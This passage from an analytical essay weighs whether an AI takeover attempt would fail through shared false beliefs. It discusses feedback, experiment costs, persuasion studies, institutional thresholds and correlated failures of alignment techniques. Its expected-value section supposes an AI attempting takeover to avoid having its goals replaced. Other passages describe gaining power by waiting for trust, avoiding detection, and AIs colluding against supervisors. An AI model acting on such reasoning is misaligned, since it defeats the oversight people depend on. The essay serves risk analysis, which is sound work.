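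Dewar recommends showing the list of assumptions to outsiders, with a note that these are all the ones the planners could think of. An outsider may add one that seems obvious to her, and planners find some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way. The method depends on having a reader who doesn't already think like the planners.

### Asking someone to disagree

An organisation without such a reader can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this practice in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

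In the first, which began in 1998, people sat in groups of four at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and all of them started out favouring less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw were scripted. In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

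Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position than those who had faced a sincere dissenter, who considered both sides. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have helped people convince themselves that they had been right.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a more believable devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member worked for the experimenters and typed the same script every time. In three versions, this person was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of the argument, or known to match it. In the fourth, the person was a sincere dissenter. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to suggest more solutions afterwards,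 and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to believe the argument had no such effect.

Both experiments measured what people thought of, but they couldn't measure whether people avoided a mistake, because the problems had no correct answer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) came closer to the farmer's problem by studying which evidence people look for. The study put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect.

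A devil's advocate may still be useful when there is some real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly decide how to divide money between two alternatives. They wanted to see whether the groups would keep backing a losing choice, the same tendency that would keep the second farmer drilling. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

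Someone working alone can try to write a serious case against their own decision. In the *Behavioral Scientist* interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm that does this after choosing a stock. Its staff spend several days writing a paper on why the choice is wrong, then answer questions about it. She calls the result something like a clone of real dissent, but this is her impression of one firm, and she has no comparison with firms that skip the exercise.

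An AI could order its copies to argue against its plan, as the previous section suggested, but the experiments on devil's advocates give some reason to expect little from this. However, role-playing seems to fail with people partly because listeners treat someone who is acting a part differently from someone who means it. An AI might judge an argument the same way whoever made it, so this result may not apply to it. It is probably safer to apply the more general finding that people who really start from different beliefs look for different evidence.

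### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem requires less of other people. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who recorded the story of the fire lieutenant, popularised the method. He said a 1989 study found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in that study gave about 30% more reasons, and that nobody assessed whether the reasons were good.

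Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, using one of five methods. Imagining failure (a premortem) lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence helps people who are too confident, but the students never carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

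Engineers at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, have used premortems on real projects. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run such facilities, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years and judged the technique very good at bringing out risks. However, the reviewers used the technique themselves and did not run a controlled experiment.

Premortems may not expose a shared mistake. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that they reduce overconfidence, but that people blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad weather, and seldom on their own skill or effort. A farmer who ran one would think of broken drills and late crews, and could prepare for all of them without ever questioning how she had read the map.

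### Steering instead of predicting

The strongest objection to the whole argument about shared mistakes is that the planner may never need to find its mistake. A planner that acts in small steps and corrects itself can succeed with a much less accurate model than one that works everything out beforehand.

Suppose a sailor is heading for a harbour 20 kilometres away, and her compass is off by 5 degrees. If she sets a course and locks the wheel, she will miss the harbour by about 1.7 kilometres. If she instead checks her position by satellite after every kilometre and sets a new course, she will end up within about 100 metres of it. Her compass is still off by 5 degrees, and she may never notice, but the error doesn't build up over the whole voyage because she starts each leg from where she really is.

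Without the satellite, three boats steering by this compass would all have missed the harbour, because they would have shared its error. A single boat can reach the harbour if it uses feedback to correct its course.

Several commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* defend the power of a superintelligence in this way. One writes that intelligence is less about predicting things than about acting to push events in the intended direction. Another replies that no agent can control more than it can predict. That is true in a sense, but the sailor needs only a rough prediction of the next kilometre.

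In *Shaping the Future*, the policy researchers Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) similarly recommend policies with built-in ways of changing as circumstances change. Their example from climate policy is a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive. A government can adopt such a policy without first settling what the cuts will cost.

The reply is right that a planner can survive an ordinary error in its world model if it can see its results and adjust. Many of the failures in earlier sections, including Russia's in 2022, would have been less serious if the planners had done this.

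### When correction fails

To correct its mistakes from feedback, a planner still has to be right about which way its actions push things. The sailor can tolerate a compass that is wrong by 5 degrees, but one wrong by 180 degrees would take her further from the harbour with every correction. An AI that tried to calm people's suspicions could fail in the same way if each reassurance made them more suspicious, because it would respond by reassuring them more.

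Some steps also can't be taken back. The sailor can correct her course after one kilometre only if she hasn't already hit a rock. If a planner's first serious failure would end the attempt, it can't correct its plan afterwards, so it has to rely on prediction for that step. It can sometimes divide the step into smaller ones, but some things are hard to test on a small scale, such as whether people would notice a bid for power.

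Slow feedback causes a different kind of trouble. Imagine a man in a shower that is 10 degrees too cold. Every minute, he turns the tap by exactly the difference he feels. If the water responds at once, the temperature is right after the first turn. Suppose instead that the water he feels reflects the position of the tap a minute earlier:

1. After the first turn the tap is in the right place, but the water he feels is still cold.
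2. He turns it again by the same amount, and it is now set 10 degrees too hot.
3. The setting goes on swinging between 10 degrees too hot and 10 degrees too cold and never settles.

If he corrects only half the error he feels, the setting stays within one degree of the correct one from the sixth minute on. A longer delay would require smaller corrections. A planner that gets slow feedback therefore has to adjust gradually, even if it reasons very fast.

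Opponents who react are harder to steer than water in a pipe, because they can resist. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that chaos makes a system easy to steer for someone who understands it well enough, since a tiny push can have a large effect. Another answers that this becomes much harder when other agents are steering too. If they watch more closely and respond faster, they can undo the effect of the push with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. They can also make some of their choices at random, so that nobody can predict them. A cleverer planner may still win, but the result also depends on how good each side's feedback loops are.

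### What experiments cost

A planner that can't calculate everything in advance has to experiment. The computational physicist whose band-gap example appeared earlier argues that experimenting would slow down an AI that wanted to take control, lead it to make mistakes and expose it. In his view, the plans people usually imagine seem quick because each new device in them works the first time. If one doesn't, the AI needs equipment and staff to find out why, and every experiment takes time to prepare and run.

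*Contra EY*, a 2022 forum post answering Yudkowsky, estimates that an AI would need around thirty years of trial and error before it could do without human workers. The post bases this estimate on cases such as the development of aircraft. The Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Lockheed designed and built a new jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but engineers by then had decades of experience with aircraft.

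Commenters on the post object that these intervals are weak evidence of how long the experiments themselves took. Inventors often had to wait for better materials, and submarines improved slowly partly because few people were under pressure to work on them. One commenter agrees that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but doubts that it would be as slow as humans. He thinks the need for secrecy might slow it a great deal, and human cooperation would speed it up.

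The objection is a good one, since thirty years of history may contain only a few years of waiting for results. But some of that is waiting for physical processes. An engineer quoted in the post says that new computer chips take about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished products. He can imagine a superintelligence shortening that, but asks whether it could get it down to ten weeks or to one. If a planner needed ten rounds of testing, each depending on the last, they would take almost two years at ten weeks per round, or ten weeks at one week per round. Nobody knows how many rounds it would need, because that depends on how many of its beliefs are wrong in ways that matter, and it would be running the tests to find that out.

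Mistakes are the second drawback on the physicist's list. Experiments would catch many of the errors from approximate calculations. Others would show up only once the plan was under way, and some of those might be impossible to fix.

He considers exposure the most important drawback of experimenting. A plan to take control usually depends on people not opposing it, and each experiment gives them another chance to notice. If each one had a 5% chance of alerting somebody, twenty would have a 64% chance. He concludes that watching for such experiments could be a valuable safety measure. The planner therefore risks detection whenever it runs a test that could reveal a false assumption about people.

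## How strong a reason is this to expect an AI takeover attempt to fail?

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it. A review in Lawfare, a law and security site, replies that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals, what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, and whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The argument about shared mistakes bears directly only on the third question.

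### Refuting one plan

The best-known takeover plan comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. An AI orders custom proteins over the internet and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins build microscopic machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at once. *Contra EY* breaks this plan into engineering steps and objects to the unstated assumption that everything the AI designs will work without trial and error.

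According to the post, an AI would also need a way to keep running after a takeover. Even a pencil depends on loggers, railways, graphite mines, rubber plantations and tens of millions of workers. An AI that killed those people before it had machines to replace them would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. Taking over existing factories wouldn't be enough, because even highly automated ones make a fixed range of products and need people to supply, adjust and test them.

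But Yudkowsky calls his protein plan a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence should find something at least as good. A flaw in that plan therefore doesn't refute him. A critic has to find something that every plan needs, and the supply chain comes close, since any AI that wants to outlast humanity must keep its computers running. However, an AI can see this problem as easily as a critic can, and could spend years preparing for it. So the supply chain is a better reason to expect a slow takeover than to expect a hidden mistake.

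The forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* gives a more general argument for expecting mistakes. In the comments, its author argues that theoretical knowledge mostly comes from trying things and recording what happened, so an AI attempting something radically new will have no existing knowledge to guide it. But the author thinks this makes a superintelligence more dangerous, because it might kill people by accident. They expect mistakes to reduce the risk of deliberate killing only a little, since wiping out humanity would not stay difficult for long.

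One commenter there imagines an AI that thinks for the equivalent of a thousand years and then makes a hundred first attempts at once, only one of which has to work. The hundred attempts protect the AI from bad luck, but only the thinking could make a shared assumption less likely to be false. Another commenter expects thinking to achieve a great deal, because an AI could simulate atoms, use the results to model molecules, and continue up through cells and people to the whole world. Since countless atoms obey the same few rules, such a simulation needs much less data than a model fitted directly to human behaviour. That is a good point about data, but the simulation would still need a lot of computation, and an error in the model of molecules would carry over into every model built on it.

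People often express a related worry, that humanity must get AI right on the first critical try because it can't learn from a fatal failure. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that any action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if the action would be disastrous were the assumption false. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, but nobody needs to worry, because it almost certainly isn't.

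An AI's bid for power is also a critical try. As a commenter on *We will be around in 30 years* says, the AI has to get it right the first time too. But people sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough under safer but sufficiently similar conditions. An AI might practise persuasion, programming and running a business by doing the jobs people gave it. It would have much less chance to practise fighting people who knew they were under attack.

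### Better than its opponents

An AI with a flawed world model may still win if its opponents' models are worse. A commenter on the mistakes post notes that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but errors of that kind don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would only have to make slightly better decisions, slightly more consistently, than any group of humans opposing it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* says that a moderately superhuman AI might win because people respond incompetently.

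Small advantages add up in a long contest. A player who wins 52% of independent rounds has about a 90% chance of winning the majority of 1,001 rounds. But that player also loses about 480 rounds. If each lost round had a 1% chance of exposing an AI's secret bid for power, the bid would stay hidden through 480 losses less than 1% of the time. A slight edge is therefore most useful to an AI that can recover from frequent losses, such as one competing openly for money or influence.

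The size of a side's head start also matters. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a hypothetical strategy game between a superintelligence and people. The superintelligence may win easily from an equal start, but a great human player who starts 30 seconds earlier would probably beat it consistently, because thinking faster doesn't make the game run faster. People start with control of the power stations, armies and data centers, but this advantage shrinks as they hand some of that control to AI systems.

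Being better than an opponent also doesn't help with a physical problem. Without an aquifer, the farmer's wells stay dry even if her neighbour has a worse map. Likewise, an AI whose plan depends on a new machine has to be right about the machine. This reply is therefore strongest for routes that depend on outwitting people and weakest for routes that depend on untested technology.

### How well AI systems predict people

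Forecasting tests measure part of the skill an AI would need to outwit people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench, in which people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. It grades them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best model. It expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In a summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among hundreds of entrants.

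These results make it hard to claim that AI systems cannot predict human affairs. But many of the questions are about kinds of events that have happened often, such as price changes or election results. A forecaster can do well on them by starting from how often similar events have occurred, and nobody has such a record for AI takeover attempts.

Experiments on persuasion come closer to what an AI would do to people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had participants hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where one of them did better. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

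Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with about 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This could be a problem for an AI that has to keep many people's trust for months while they discuss its claims with each other, even if it may not matter in a single conversation. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the studies are better evidence that the skill exists than of how strong it can become.

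### From persuading people to predicting institutions

A persuasive AI may still misjudge an institution, because people in institutions react to one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how much these reactions can matter. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a government department that receives an unlawful order.

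Suppose the department has 100 officials. One will refuse the order whatever the others do. A second will refuse once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who will refuse once 99 have. The first refusal leads to the second, and eventually all 100 refuse. If the second official instead waits for two refusals, only the first official refuses and the other 99 obey. So an AI that wrongly believed the second official would wait for two refusals would expect 99 officials to obey when all 100 would refuse, even if it was exactly right about everyone else.

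An AI could sometimes avoid the problem by focusing on the first few officials, whose decisions matter most. But it would have to know who they were, and a crisis could change which officials those are. The police officer who sold information to Russian agents before 2022 might have behaved quite predictably until he realised he was helping an invasion.

It is also easier to get feedback on persuading individuals than on how institutions would respond to a takeover attempt. A company can test a persuasive model in thousands of conversations and measure opinions after each one, but nobody can repeatedly test how an army, a central bank and an electricity company would behave together after learning that an AI was trying to seize power. An average change in opinion also doesn't show whether a particular engineer will disconnect a data centre. Evidence that AI systems persuade individuals well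 should therefore raise our estimate of what they could do quietly more than our estimate of what they could do once institutions began to resist.

### Why an AI might try despite poor odds

An AI doesn't need good odds if it has little to lose. Let S be how much it values a successful takeover, F how much it values the result of a failed one, and B how much it values the best alternative to trying. If p is its chance of success, an AI that maximises expected value will try when

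pS + (1 − p)F > B

which means that p must be greater than (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose S is 1 and F is 0. An AI that expects to achieve a lot by cooperating might have a B of 0.6, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%. Another AI learns that its developers are about to replace its goals. That future is worth almost nothing by its current goals, so its B might be 0.02, and it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 2%.

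Awareness of its own fallibility restrains an AI only if it has something worth keeping. Suppose both AIs calculate a 90% chance of success, then lower it to 30% to allow for model uncertainty. The first AI gives up the idea, but the second goes ahead because it has nothing worth keeping.

If this reply is right, attempts are more likely, but they are no more likely to succeed. A desperate AI may act before it has prepared properly, and its developers may catch it. Carlsmith counts this as one way people can still learn from failures that are not fatal.

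### When the attempt fails badly

The false belief that ruins a plan can also be the reason an AI tries it. An AI that needs a chance of success above 60% will do nothing if it correctly puts its chance at 30%. But if it wrongly believes that nobody will notice its preparations, it may put its chance at 90% and begin. So overconfident plans should be more common among actual attempts than among all the plans AIs consider. This is a reason to expect more attempts to fail than the AIs predict, but also to expect some attempts that a better-informed AI would not make.

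A failed takeover attempt can still kill many people. Russia gave up trying to take Kyiv, but the war went on. *Contra EY* considers an AI that wants only to destroy humanity and doesn't care whether it survives. Such an AI would not need a supply chain, and might try to trick one country into a nuclear attack on another. It argues that people could already cause such disasters without AI, so an AI would raise the risk only somewhat, and that more exotic methods would still take decades of trial and error.

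That answer is less reassuring than it sounds. As the post notes, people have come close to nuclear war by accident, so even a modest increase in the risk would be serious. The shared-mistake argument also gives little reason to expect an AI to fail at causing a catastrophe. It applies when an AI needs many things to go right and keep going right, and causing a catastrophe usually takes less than ruling the world.

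### More than one AI

Even if one AI's takeover attempt fails, a later attempt by another AI may succeed. If ten AIs make independent attempts over several years, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

If the AIs learned from similar data, though, they may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they all hold the same fatal false belief, and that otherwise each attempt has a 25% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is now only about 38%. As with the farmer's chance of water, more attempts can't raise this above a limit, here 40%, unless the later AIs learn from the earlier failures. They might, since journalists and researchers would write about a failed takeover in detail.

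AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly, if they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Carlsmith's essay distinguishes four kinds of this advantage, based on what the AIs would have to do.

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to a takeover | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
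| Coordination | Several AIs work together | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and limit their ability to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Harder than preventing coordination, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a long period, without an agreement | Notice each attempt and recover before the next |

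AIs might act at about the same time without having communicated. A war or a natural disaster could make an attempt more promising for all of them. One AI's attempt could also set off the others, which might hope to share its success or fear that its defeat would lead people to tighten security.

These cases weaken the optimistic argument most when attempts come close together. If two AIs escape six months apart, people have time to recover and find out how the first got away, but if the escapes are only days apart, they may still be dealing with the first when the second happens. Carlsmith also thinks people will probably need powerful AIs to keep other powerful AIs in check. If so, a single false belief about how those guards behave could leave people relying on guards that all side against them.

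### Routes that assume very little

A plan with fewer assumptions has fewer ways of failing. If a plan needs five independent beliefs to be true, and each has a 95% chance, there is a 77% chance that all five are true. With thirty such beliefs, the chance falls to 21%. The protein plan in *AGI Ruin* needs many beliefs about chemistry, manufacturing and human behaviour to be right.

An AI might instead do useful work and wait for people to give it more power. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects millions of people to let AI systems use their email, investments and bank accounts with little supervision. The commenter also expects people to keep correcting an AI's visible mistakes to make it more useful, which would improve its world model.

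This route needs no new physics, and the AI doesn't have to predict how institutions would behave in a crisis, because it tries to avoid one. The route does assume that people will keep handing over control, and that the AI, or successors that share its goals, will still be running when they have handed over enough. Companies replace their models often, so the second assumption may be more doubtful.

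This is the hardest of the five replies for an optimist to answer. The shared-mistake argument applies best to a sudden, secret attack that depends on untried technology, and much less to a gradual change in which the AI sees the result of each step before taking the next.

### Would a doubtful AI wait or bargain?

An optimist can reply that a superintelligence would know its world model might be wrong, and so would put off any takeover attempt or make a deal with people instead. Whether it would do so depends on what it wants as well as on what it believes.

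Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over today, and a year of study would raise that to 60%. If losing and being replaced are both worth nothing to it, waiting is better only if it has more than a 50% chance of still existing in a year with the same goals. It also has to care about the future almost as much as the present. An AI whose goals concerned only this week would gain nothing by waiting, although it might also have little reason to take over. A rival AI that might act first is another reason to hurry.

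Whether bargaining works depends on how much the AI values getting only part of what it wants. For example, people might offer it 1% of the world's resources if it cooperates, while a takeover attempt would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

- If value is proportional to resources, the offer is worth 0.01 to it, so it prefers an attempt with any chance above 1%.
- If value grows with the square root of resources, the offer is worth 0.1, and it prefers an attempt only if the chance is above 10%.
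- If 1% is all it can use, no attempt is worth any risk.

Doubt about its world model could lower an AI's estimate of its chances of taking over from 50% to 5%. The second AI would then accept the deal, but the first still would not. The deal also requires that people know what the AI wants, and that the AI believes they will keep their promise after it gives up its chance to attack.

Developers might try to give an AI the right kind of goals. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests designing a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral, and gives this as one reason to think that doom is not nearly certain. This kind of humility involves more than accurate probabilities, because an AI could know exactly how likely it was to be wrong and still gamble.

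An AI that waits may also make people careless. The commenter who expects people to hand over their accounts predicts that they will treat each year without a disaster as evidence that none is coming. Quiet years are good evidence against a hostile AI only if such an AI would probably have acted by then. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be harmless or hostile, and a hostile one has a 5% chance of acting each year. After ten quiet years, the chance that it is hostile is still 37%. If a hostile AI had a 50% chance of acting each year, the chance after ten quiet years would be about 0.1%.

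### Human defences can share a mistake too

AI developers also rely on backups. They combine several safety techniques, hoping that one will work if another fails, an approach called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how often the same conditions could defeat several of these techniques.

If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. If a tenth of each technique's failures have a cause common to all ten, they fail together about 1% of the time.

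Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a less capable supervisor train a more capable AI, in the hope that it will do better than its teacher.
- Debate has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them.
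- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

For each one, they ask which of seven conditions could stop it from providing safety. The table follows their discussion and marks doubtful cases as "possible".

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Techniques that avoid it |
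|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | Scientist AI |
| The AI learns early to pretend to share people's goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, possibly amplification | Debate, Scientist AI |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI | Representation engineering, amplification |
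| Training on a narrow bad task makes the AI behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification |
| AIs collude against their supervisors | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly amplification and Scientist AI | Human feedback, representation engineering |
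| Developers will not accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, amplification, possibly debate | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |

The techniques that fit most easily into current training overlap the most in what could defeat them. Every condition on the list that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. A company that adds either of these to human feedback therefore has a more varied set of techniques, but no added protection against those conditions.

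Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose an AI that was only pretending to be safe, while representation engineering doesn't depend on a human judge or on the honesty of a second AI. Dung and Mai think the two methods together could cover almost all the conditions, although both could still fail if good behaviour in training didn't carry over beyond training. Nobody has yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading general-purpose system, or that the two methods can work together.

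Scientist AI and amplification avoid many of the technical problems, but both would probably cost more or perform worse than ordinary systems. Companies in a race might refuse to use either, so both could fail for the same commercial reason. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue such methods more easily, since they face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgment rather than measurement. Two techniques can share a weakness without failing in the same cases, just as one of the farmer's wells may still have water when the map is only partly wrong. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and governance controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they analyze.

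Even with those limits, the comparison suggests that shared mistakes are a reason for worry as well as optimism. Developers may have a false belief about an AI that ruins all their defences, even if the AI has a false belief about people that ruins all its routes to power. Both could even have the same false belief, since AI systems learn much of what they know from human writing. If everyone had overestimated how quickly a government could shut down a large data centre, the AI might be too cautious and the people guarding against it too relaxed.

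People can study an AI's small failures before it is powerful enough to cause a fatal one, which gives them an advantage. They lose much of that advantage if they explain each failure away or respond by adding another technique that could fail under the same condition.
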